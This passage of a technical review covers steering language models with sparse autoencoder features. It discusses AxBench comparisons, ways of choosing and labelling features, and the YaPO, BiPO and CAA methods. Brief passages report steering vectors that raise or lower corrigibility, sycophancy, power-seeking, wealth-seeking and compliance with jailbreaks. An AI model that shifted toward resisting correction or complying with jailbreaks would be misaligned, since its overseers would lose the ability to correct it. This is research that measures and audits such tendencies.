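All the earlier experiments on whole answers edited every token. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether that is necessary. They compared texts that show a behaviour with neutral ones, took the ten features whose average strength differed most, and added their directions together into one vector v of length 1. At each token t the edit is

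x′_t = x_t + m_t α v

where α is the strength and m_t is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 1 this is ordinary steering of every token, and with p = 0.5 a coin flip decides each one. They also tried a block version, in which a single coin flip decides whether to steer the whole opening stretch of 32 or 64 tokens.

The tasks were to make continuations of toxic text less toxic and to make continuations of neutral text sound fearful or sad. Separate classifiers scored the results. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity from steering all of them. The emotion tasks required steering about 70% of the tokens to get over 75% of the full effect. Random steering outperformed a carefully written prompt in five of the six combinations of model and task, though sometimes only when more than half the tokens were steered.

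Gemma 2 2B shows the same difference between the tasks.

| Chance of steering each token | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Toxicity falls quickly as more tokens are steered and then levels off, while fear rises almost in proportion to the number of steered tokens. Steering half the tokens gave 90% of the toxicity reduction seen at 0.9, but only 43% of the gain in fear. Occasional steering may be enough to remove a behaviour, but adding an emotion to neutral text seems to require sustained steering.

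Text quality improved as the fraction of steered tokens fell. In the toxicity task on Gemma, both repetition and perplexity (how surprising another language model finds the text) rose steadily with that fraction. Part of the improvement could come from less steering in total, because Eshraghi and colleagues set the steering strength α once, for steering every token, and kept it fixed as they lowered the fraction p. When they tuned α separately for each fraction, the best value rose as the fraction fell. They describe frequency and strength as partly interchangeable ways to get the same effect. A better test would therefore compare sparse steering with a weaker edit on every token, tuned to produce the same change in behaviour.

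Random gating was one of several safeguards. Every run rescaled the edited activation to its original length, kept its component along v within a fixed range, and penalised repeated words. In one check on Gemma, these three measures cut perplexity from roughly 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third, a large effect given that they do not determine which tokens receive the edit.

Text can score highly even when it is badly written. The classifier gave a 98% probability of fear to one half-steered continuation that drifted into an ungrammatical account of a Covid infection. The experiments included no test like MMLU or GSM8K, so it is unknown whether editing fewer tokens would prevent the kind of loss seen in Phi-3.

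The position of the steered tokens may also matter. On Gemma, the block version with a 32-token opening and p = 0.9 steered about 27% of the generated tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230, while randomly steering about 29% of tokens reduced it by 0.193. With a 64-token opening and a similar share of tokens steered, the block version did worse than random steering, so these results don't establish a general rule for choosing tokens. Random selection is still a useful baseline, because a method that learns where to steer should at least do better than random steering at the same rate.

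## AxBench: do features steer as well as simpler methods?

The 2024 experiments did little to compare features with other steering methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them directly with prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering vector, and features ranked near the bottom. Later papers have challenged that result, with partial success.

### How the benchmark works

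AxBench tests the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 500 concepts per layer. About 70% of the concepts concern ordinary text, 15% mathematics and 15% code. Each concept is the label of an SAE feature in Gemma Scope, which ought to help SAEs.

Each method has to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-4o-mini rates every answer on concept, instruction and fluency, the three scales that the Eiffel Tower experiment borrowed. An answer's score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and a method's score is the average over all answers.

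Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen collected on the same scales show how the scoring works. They steered Gemma 2 9B with a feature for alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening". The model replied "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency:

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

Steered with a feature for China, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. The ordinary average of these scores is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. An edit therefore has to be strong enough to introduce the concept and weak enough to keep the answer on topic.

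The scales are coarse. Under the judge's instructions, reprinted in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), the second rating depends only on whether the text is on the instruction's topic, regardless of how informative it is, so a wrong answer on the right subject can get full marks. AxBench also has no counterpart to MMLU or GSM8K, so it would not detect the kind of damage that O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3.

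### The methods and their scores

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept, and this goes in front of the user's request.
- **Fine-tuning.** Full fine-tuning and LoRA train on example answers that contain the concept. LoReFT trains on the same kind of data but learns a low-rank edit to the activations instead of the weights.
- **Difference-in-means.** The steering vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
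- **ReFT-r1.** This method, new in AxBench, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples and uses it both to detect the concept and to steer.
- **SAE.** The edit adds the direction of the feature whose label supplied the concept.

ReFT-r1 ("rank-1 representation fine-tuning") is the closest rival to an SAE feature, because it too ends up as a single direction w with a readable name. It scores how strongly the concept is present on token t as

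a_t = ReLU(w · x_t)

and during training it adds w to every token's activation, multiplied by the average of the largest few scores. Training adjusts w until the edited model gives high probability to answers containing the concept, with a penalty that pushes the remaining scores towards zero. The direction is thus learned for its effect on the output. An SAE learns its directions only to rebuild activations, and any effect on the output is a by-product.

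The table gives the scores that Wu and colleagues obtained.

| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

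On the 9B model, prompting scored between five and eight times as high as SAE features. Difference-in-means, which requires a subtraction but no training, also beat SAE features in every column, though only narrowly at layer 31. SAEs have the advantage of needing no labelled examples for each concept, unlike every higher-scoring method except prompting. But Wu and colleagues also released dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions as large as an SAE's, so SAEs are no longer the only source of ready-made directions.

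AxBench also tests whether a method can recognise that a text contains the concept. The results appear on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks the steering methods. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference-in-means averages 0.942 and the labelled SAE feature 0.695. Using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detects the concept raises the SAE average to 0.917, close to the leaders. This better detection did not improve steering, where the features picked this way score 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 of the originals.

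### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argue that features have two roles. An input feature responds to a pattern in the text, and an output feature makes the model produce certain words. Labels come from the texts that activate a feature, so someone who picks features by label will often pick an input feature that steers badly.

To tell the two apart, they first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the direction, skipping the layers in between. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list.

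For the output score they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by ten times the strongest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest for the next position, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the value of P with steering minus its value without. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is nearly 1 for any token close to the top, and the score is then practically the probability itself. A feature scores 0.8 if steering it makes one of its own listed words the next word about 80% of the time. The test needs no examples of the concept and takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU.

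A feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 has "hair" and its variants at the top of its token list, with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. When this feature was steered at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 has variants of "primary" on its list, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering it moderately had no visible effect, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

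A feature rarely has both a high input score and a high output score, and the two scores peak at different depths. In a random sample of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. DSPA, a method for steering towards human preferences, also edits features in late layers. Oddly, some of the few features with two high scores steered the model towards words that tend to accompany their top tokens. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

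On AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, Arad and colleagues discarded every feature with an output score below 0.1. The remaining features had an average steering score of 0.546 at layer 20, about 91% of LoRA's, and 0.470 at layer 31, higher than ReFT-r1's. In the abstract of the published version, they describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that matches existing supervised methods.

The improvement from filtering is measured against the scores in AxBench. In the filtering study's own run, unfiltered features already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Relative to the study's own unfiltered scores, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 but by only 1.2 at layer 31, where three quarters of the apparent gain was present before filtering.

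Some of the unexplained gain may come from the scoring. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, while AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer first. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Both score zero in AxBench. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. An edit can therefore score well under this rule even if some answers ignore the concept and others ignore the instruction. However, Arad and colleagues also passed on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the error term, which may have made the answers somewhat less fluent and lowered their scores.

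The filtered score is also hard to compare with those of other methods, because it covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500. A feature passes by promoting specific words, and concepts that amount to specific words may be easy for every method. SAELogits, another SAE-based method from 2026, gives a better idea of what features can do when no concepts are left out. Over all 500 concepts at layer 31 of the 9B model, it scores 0.351, which is two and a half times the original SAE result but still below ReFT-r1 and a third of the score for prompting.

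Still, the choice of features matters, and other work agrees that the usual ways of choosing them are poor. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models and found only a weak association between how interpretable an SAE was and how well it steered (a rank correlation of about 0.30). Choosing features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token improved steering by about 50% compared with choosing them by output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the common practice of taking the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is suboptimal across several tasks. An SAE often splits one concept among several features, and features whose directions are close to that of a trained concept detector tend to steer about equally well, including those the ranking leaves out.

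### Labels from tagged forum posts

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected the labels as much as the features. Their alternative to having a language model write a label is to look for one that people have already supplied. Stack Exchange is a family of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts, with "baseball" for example. The pipeline takes posts from 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and matches features to tags:

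1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, count this as a prediction that the post has the tag.
2. Compare the predictions with the real tags, trying thresholds from 5% to 95% and keeping the best.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best remaining pairs of feature and tag.

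The quality of a match is a version of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how many predicted posts have the tag) and recall (how many tagged posts the feature finds):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. In the ordinary formula c is 1, which makes scores for rare and common tags hard to compare. Jørgensen and Hansen set c for each tag as if exactly one post in a thousand had it. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so a false positive counts ten times as much as a false negative. The highest-scoring features are therefore active across much of a tagged post and rarely elsewhere.

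They applied this to layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of 131,000 features with about ten active per token. For every pair, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions and chose the best by cross-validation, so each answer was scored at a strength chosen using other answers. They present tuning strength separately for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, describe AxBench as already tuning strength for each concept. If that is right, this tuning explains little of the gain.

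On several forums, the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, but never as well as prompting. A control with 100 random features and their usual Neuronpedia labels scored close to AxBench's result, so the original low result is reproducible and the improvement comes from the pipeline. The features nearly matched prompting on the concept rating alone. The rest of the gap came mostly from lower fluency and less attention to the instruction. The paper calls feature steering "controlled damage" and does not recommend it for production.

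This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated the best features, but much weaker evidence that features rival LoRA. The pipeline starts from a large dictionary and a large collection of tags and keeps the 50 pairs that fit best, so it tests only concepts that some feature already matches well. A developer who wants less flattery, or answers that admit uncertainty, needs a feature for that particular concept, and the experiment doesn't measure how often one exists.

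The concepts were also easier. Prompting scored higher on the forum tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, probably because the model understands a plain tag better, as Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but they did not retrain it on them. They used its published score on the old concepts, so "close to LoRA" compares features on easy concepts with LoRA on harder ones. They tested features and prompting with the same tags and instructions, and prompting scored higher.

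Removing the output score from the pipeline made only a modest difference, which suggests that choosing features that match human tags well already selects ones that affect the output. The chosen features also steered better than random ones even when the judge scored both against their old Neuronpedia labels, so the pipeline had found better features as well as better labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, Jørgensen and Hansen could not get the Llama Scope features to steer well.

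The judge's scores are somewhat noisy. When a feature for Spain was turned up, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. The judge also gave 0 to a biography of Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird, written under a feature for ornithology. In a small trial, students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but showed no clear bias for or against any method.

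### Learned steering overtakes prompting

Prompting has since lost first place to methods that don't use interpretable features. On Stanford NLP's leaderboard, HyperSteer is slightly ahead of prompting, but only on concepts seen in training. HyperSteer trains a network to turn a written description of a concept into a steering vector.

Jin and colleagues went further with FLAS (flow-based activation steering). FLAS also takes a written description, but instead of adding one vector it moves the activation in N small steps:

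h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

Here c is the description, T sets the overall strength, and v is a small trained network that computes the direction of each step from the current activation. An ordinary steering vector is the special case in which v depends only on c. After training on 16,000 concepts, FLAS with three steps scored 1.015 on new concepts with the 2B model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With the 9B model it scored 1.113, only slightly above prompting's 1.091. Using one step instead of three lowered the 2B score to 0.837.

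Much of the weakness of SAE features in AxBench may therefore come from making the same edit at every token, which difference-in-means also does. FLAS makes a different edit at each token, as trained feature adapters do, but its edits are dense vectors from a network with 98 million to 255 million parameters, and people can't read them as a list of features. There is now little reason to use an SAE if the only aim is control. The remaining reason to use features is that people can understand what they changed, provided the features are labelled accurately.

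### One feature at many strengths

The usual way to confirm a feature's label is to steer the feature once, at a moderate strength, and see whether the expected behaviour appears. This check is one cell of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's "steering grid". The columns are steering strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the rows are a single feature, three features together, and a random direction that disturbs the activations by a similar amount. They filled in parts of the grid for Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using open-ended questions, such as what fascinates the model, and unrelated tasks, such as a recipe for tomato soup.

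The clearest case is a Gemma feature whose label concerns an AI's disclaimers about itself and comparisons with humans. The feature was steered while the model answered three introspective questions, with 36 answers at each steering strength.

| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers in a "we" voice | State of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | Highly repetitive |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | Normal |
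| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | Normal |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | Normal |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | Mostly normal |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | Highly repetitive |

Turning the feature down reduced disclaimers, as expected from its label, but it also unexpectedly made the model speak as "we" in every answer. At −200 the text was as varied as normal text, so the model's style had changed and its output had not broken down.

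Turning up a Qwen feature with a similar label about disclaimers to +500 cut the share of answers with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, so this example is weaker evidence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then had Claude models label the feature again without knowing where the samples came from. The models described introspective reflection when labelling from ordinary answers, and both wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic" when labelling from steered ones. They did not reproduce the original label about disclaimers from either set.

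The second row of the grid covers features in combination. The experimenters turned down three Qwen features by 500, individually and together. The features were labelled as being about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, with no apparent link to soup recipes. Turning down any one of them left the soup recipe intact, but turning down all three produced recipes with a normal layout and meaningless codes in place of content, such as a difficulty level of "Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 answers across all prompts. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, damaged the text in various ways but never produced such codes in 360 answers.

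Three edits also disturb the model more than one, and tests with random directions help separate the effect of the edit's size from the effect of the features chosen. Of 2,400 answers produced with random directions of similar size, 6 triggered the detector for meaningless codes, and most of those were false alarms. On all three models, feature directions harmed unrelated tasks more than random directions that moved the activations as far. The evidence that the combination of features matters is less consistent, because steering a single Llama feature downwards, hard enough to match the size of the joint edit, did about as much damage as steering all three together.

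The study also found that a check common in steering experiments, which looks for repeated words or very short answers, can miss broken text. In some cells it flagged no answers even though the variety of the vocabulary had fallen to about a third of normal. The check missed the problem because the model was repeating whole phrases instead of single words.

It is not known how often labels fail in this way. A screen of 50 Qwen features flagged one more candidate, which turned out to be only repetition. But the screen had little chance of finding a clean case, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths needed to change its style. The labels were also based on the model's answers to the study's prompts, whereas Neuronpedia uses a broad body of text. A label based on more varied text might have covered the second behaviour.

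### What an auditor can take from a label

If an audit of a steered model lists a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" with its strength reduced, the label gives the auditor some evidence about when the edit matters most. But the auditor still doesn't know whether the model has become less cautious, started to say "we", or both. Similarly, in the bias study, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias made the answers more biased.

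Better labels would help. Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering with features carefully matched to human tags mostly produced the tagged topic, and they regard successful steering as confirmation that a label is correct. But the grid results show that this confirmation holds only for the strength and direction tested. An auditor should therefore steer each important feature at the strengths the intervention actually uses, and in both directions if the intervention uses both. As a first pass, an auditor could compute the output score for a dictionary of 16,000 features in about 27 hours on one GPU. However, that score only measures effects on particular words, so it could miss a feature that makes answers more evasive or more flattering without promoting any particular word.

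Testing features one at a time is also not enough when an intervention edits many at once. Turning down the three Qwen features separately would have made each look harmless to recipes and missed their combined effect. A trained adapter may change dozens of features on every token, so an auditor has to ablate its edits in groups as well as individually.

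## YaPO: learning one sparse steering vector from preferences

A fixed steering vector can spread one edit over many features, which makes it more flexible than a single hand-picked feature. It is also simpler than an adapter that computes a new edit at every token. YaPO ("yet another policy optimisation"), from January 2026, learns such a vector from preference pairs, combining the older ideas of building a vector in feature space and training a vector on preferences.

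### Averaging activations

The simplest way to make a steering vector for a behaviour is to average differences in activations. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which runs the model on two copies of each multiple-choice question. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference in activations at that letter, similar to difference-in-means in AxBench. The experimenter then adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at every token after the user's prompt. Making a vector takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

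Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. In the 13B model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector did not work on this test. The probability of the sycophantic answer fell slightly from 0.63 whether they added or subtracted the vector.

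Sparse activation steering (SAS) makes the same kind of comparison on SAE-encoded activations, so its steering vector is a list of features with strengths. Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025) report in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* that on Gemma 2 these vectors steer about as well as dense ones and become sparser as the SAE's dictionary grows.

### Aiming a vector at chosen features

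Adding a feature's direction doesn't always produce more of that feature. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a Gemma feature that is active on the month in dates like "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. To anticipate such effects, they steered the model with 50,000 different vectors, ran the SAE on the resulting text, and fitted a linear map from the vector x to the change in each feature:

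ŷ = xM + b

Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), uses this map in reverse. It takes the column of M for the desired feature, the direction that raises it most, and subtracts a direction that raises the features that tend to increase under any steering.

Feature guided activation additions (FGAA) can target several features instead of one. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, subtract average SAE codes as SAS does, then discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens or that respond mainly to the start-of-text marker. They keep only the strongest few, between one and eight in their main tests, and use Chalnev's linear map to find a vector that should produce them.

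They tested nine goals, such as anger, praise and talk of weddings, and multiplied a judge's score for the behaviour by its score for coherence. On Gemma 2 2B, the average product was 0.14 for a single SAE feature, 0.22 for CAA, 0.37 for SAE-TS and 0.47 for FGAA. On the 9B model, FGAA's lead over SAE-TS was smaller, at 0.40 to 0.35, and CAA did better than FGAA on four of the nine goals.

FGAA's target is short enough to print with its labels, so a reader can spot odd entries and test whether they matter. In a ten-feature version of the target for praise, most entries concern encouragement, admiration or good wishes, but the largest is for sentence starters and transitional phrases, and the fifth largest is for mathematical notation.

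### Learning a vector from preference pairs

All these methods take their vector or their target from texts that the model reads. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, argue that this can misrepresent what the model would do. One of CAA's wealth-seeking questions offers a choice between keeping some buried gold secret and telling the authorities. Cao and colleagues appended the letter of the answer that keeps it secret, added the wealth-seeking vector, and let Llama 2 continue. The model advised against claiming the gold and recommended integrity. CAA had included the activation at that letter in its average as an example of wealth-seeking, although the model was about to argue for the opposite.

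Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector v on complete responses. For a prompt q with a better response y_w and a worse one y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( sβ log[π_sv(y_w|q) / π(y_w|q)] − sβ log[π_sv(y_l|q) / π(y_l|q)] )

Here π is the unmodified model, π_sv is the same model with s times v added at one layer, and s is +1 or −1 with equal chance at each training step. When s is +1, this is the DPO loss with the unmodified model as the reference and only v being trained. When s is −1, the signs flip, which trains v to make the worse response relatively more likely when it is subtracted. Training with both signs lets one vector push the behaviour in either direction.

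### How YaPO edits an activation

Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, keep BiPO's loss but move the vector into the SAE's code, so that v has one entry per feature. For each token's activation x, the edit has four steps:

1. Encode x to get the feature strengths f.
2. Add sλv, where λ sets the overall strength, and replace any negative results with zero (the ReLU).
3. Decode the altered code.
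4. Add back the error x − x_hat, as in clamping.

The rest of the model then runs as usual. Training starts with every entry of v at zero and updates only v, keeping the language model and the SAE frozen.

Since the decoder is linear, the steps reduce to

x′ = x + Σ_i [ReLU(f_i + sλv_i) − f_i] d_i

where d_i is again the direction of feature i. Suppose λ and s are both 1. If v_i is +2, a feature at strength 3 rises to 5 and an inactive one rises to 2, so every token receives the same addition, 2d_i. If v_i is −2, a feature at strength 3 falls to 1, but an inactive feature stays at zero and the edit does nothing. YaPO's vector is fixed, but its negative entries act only on tokens where the feature is present. Without negative entries it would do exactly what an ordinary dense vector does.

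The paper calls YaPO "reference-free", but the loss divides by the unsteered model's probabilities, as BiPO's does. The unsteered model is therefore still a reference, although it doesn't require a second copy of the weights. The printed objective also lacks BiPO's minus sign, so minimising it as written would train the vector to favour the worse response. This is presumably a misprint, given how well the trained vectors perform.

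### The cultural questions

Bounhar and colleagues tested YaPO mainly on everyday cultural knowledge. Their dataset has 45,354 questions on 52 topics, such as meals, greetings and mourning, for 15 countries or regions in five languages. One question is what families usually have for dessert after lunch. The American answer is cookies, brownies, ice cream or fruit, and the British one is a fruit crumble with custard. Each question comes in a localised form, which names the country, and a non-localised form, in which dialect and context are the only clues to the country.

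Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote the answers in the role of an expert on each country, and the team then filtered them. The "correct" answers are therefore Gemini's descriptions of what is typical. The *YaPO* code release from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind most of the work, includes the script that makes the preference pairs. The script uses Gemini's answer as the better response and Gemma's own output as the worse one. A vector trained on these pairs may partly learn to imitate Gemini's style, and some of the "worse" responses may be correct.

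The main experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of about 65,000 features at layer 15. To choose the layer, the team copied activations from localised prompts into runs on non-localised ones and looked for the layer where this most increased the probability of the local answer. They trained a separate vector for each country, which took about ten minutes on eight GPUs. They compared YaPO with the unsteered model, CAA, SAS and BiPO. They did not include a LoRA baseline or a steering prompt of the kind that performed best in AxBench, although the localised questions do give the model the country's name.

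### Faster training

The YaPO and BiPO losses both start at about 0.69, the value when the vector is zero. YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. Bounhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the SAE, whose separated features should give cleaner gradients.

The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The training settings list a single learning rate, and the optimiser, AdamW, initially moves each entry by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. YaPO has about 65,000 entries, while a dense vector for this model has 2,304, so one YaPO step can shift the activation much further. Tuning BiPO's learning rate separately, or training YaPO with random directions in place of the SAE's, would show how much this matters.

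The accuracy of CAA and SAS often collapsed when the steering strength λ exceeded about 0.5, while YaPO sometimes did best at 1.5 or 2. These values are also hard to compare, because λ multiplies vectors of different lengths, so the same λ can produce edits of different sizes.

### Accuracy by language

The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, in per cent, with both prompt types mixed.

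| Language | Unsteered | CAA | SAS | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7 | 46.1 | 46.2 | 39.0 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 24.8 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 29.2 | 39.3 |
| Portuguese | 24.1 | 41.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 | 41.7 |
| Arabic | 19.3 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Hindi | 31.0 | 50.2 | 41.6 | 32.3 | 56.8 |

YaPO has the highest average in every language, but its lead over CAA is only 0.7 points in Portuguese and 1.1 in Spanish. It leads in 10 of the 15 countries or regions. CAA does better for the United States (66.2% against 57.5%) and Brazil, and SAS does better for Spain, Morocco and Mozambique (46.0% against 32.1% for Mozambique). CAA also has a higher average than YaPO on non-localised Spanish questions (33.9% against 31.8%).

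CAA involves no training, yet it beats BiPO in every language except Arabic. BiPO may not have converged, which would fit its high loss. If so, BiPO is a poorly tuned baseline, and YaPO's narrower lead over CAA is a better measure of YaPO's value than its large lead over BiPO.

Some of the scores are also close to chance. Arabic questions have five options, one for each of four countries or regions and a Western one, so random guessing would score about 20%. On Moroccan questions, YaPO raised accuracy from 11.6% to 13.6%, which is still below chance.

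Bounhar and colleagues say that YaPO consistently closes the accuracy gap between localised and non-localised questions. In percentage points, the gap narrowed in English but widened in Spanish, from 11.3 to 14.5, and in Portuguese, from 4.3 to 5.8. It shrank in those two languages only on the paper's own measure, which divides the gap by average accuracy.

The ranking changes when the model writes its own answers, which a judge model scored out of 10 for language, accuracy, cultural fit and content.

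| Language | Unsteered | CAA | SAS | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.55 | 3.63 | 6.57 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
| Spanish | 5.57 | 2.64 | 5.62 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
| Portuguese | 5.49 | 2.60 | 5.45 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.93 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi | 4.24 | 2.25 | 4.48 | 4.46 | 5.21 |

CAA seriously damages longer text, so its good multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of how well it works there. BiPO leads in three languages. YaPO leads in Arabic and, by a wide margin, in Hindi, but it makes the English answers worse than no steering. Averaged over the five languages, YaPO scores 5.27 and BiPO 5.24, so BiPO's much higher training loss did not lead to worse writing.

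On Gemma 2 9B, the team tested only Arabic. BiPO had the best multiple-choice average (26.5%, against 25.6% for YaPO and 24.1% unsteered), and SAS had the best open-ended average (5.94, against 5.67 for YaPO and 5.22 unsteered). The team tuned the steering strength of CAA and SAS on this model but not that of BiPO or YaPO, which may have lowered YaPO's scores.

### Other behaviours and side effects

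The paper also covers hallucination, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. A judge scored each behaviour from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning more of it. On the 2B model, CAA raised the average score the most, from 1.65 without steering to 1.90, while YaPO raised it to 1.76 and BiPO to 1.68. YaPO left the jailbreak score unchanged at 1.00. These results give little support to the claim that YaPO generalises to all four behaviours.

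The MMLU results are more reassuring. The 2B model scored 57.58% unsteered and averaged between 57.1% and 57.3% for each language with YaPO. The 9B model lost about 0.1 points. These losses are far smaller than those O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3. However, Bounhar and colleagues ran MMLU only with the vectors trained on multiple-choice questions, not those for open-ended answers, and they did not test multi-step reasoning with GSM8K.

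### Is the vector sparse?

The title calls YaPO's vectors sparse and the abstract calls them interpretable, but the paper measures neither property. The loss has no penalty on the size of v's entries or on how many are non-zero, and the paper doesn't count the non-zero entries. The training settings list 68 and 98 for the two models, but these appear to be the average number of features active per token in each SAE. The paper also doesn't name any feature that a trained vector raises or lowers.

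The training procedure probably leaves some entries at zero. A ReLU normally passes no gradient when its input is exactly zero, so the entry for a feature that is never active on the training texts keeps its starting value. But any feature that is active on even one token can acquire a nonzero entry, and YaPO's weight decay shrinks entries without removing them. After training on thousands of answers, the vector could therefore involve a large part of the dictionary, even though the SAE code for each token is sparse.

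A long list of features would also be hard to interpret, because it is not unique. There are about 65,000 feature directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so many different combinations add up to the same change in the activation. A sparsity penalty would favour the shorter combinations. Without one, two training runs could produce vectors with nearly the same effect but quite different lists of features, and an auditor could take either list as an explanation when chance in training had determined which features it contained.

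One advantage of learning in feature space, for an audit, is that the vector's entries specify the edit exactly, even if there are too many to read. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* showed in 2024 that running a finished dense vector through an SAE gives misleading results. Steering vectors don't resemble the activations the SAE was trained on, and they can point against a feature's direction, which a code without negative numbers can't express. YaPO's vector is learned in feature space and can have negative entries, so it doesn't need this conversion.

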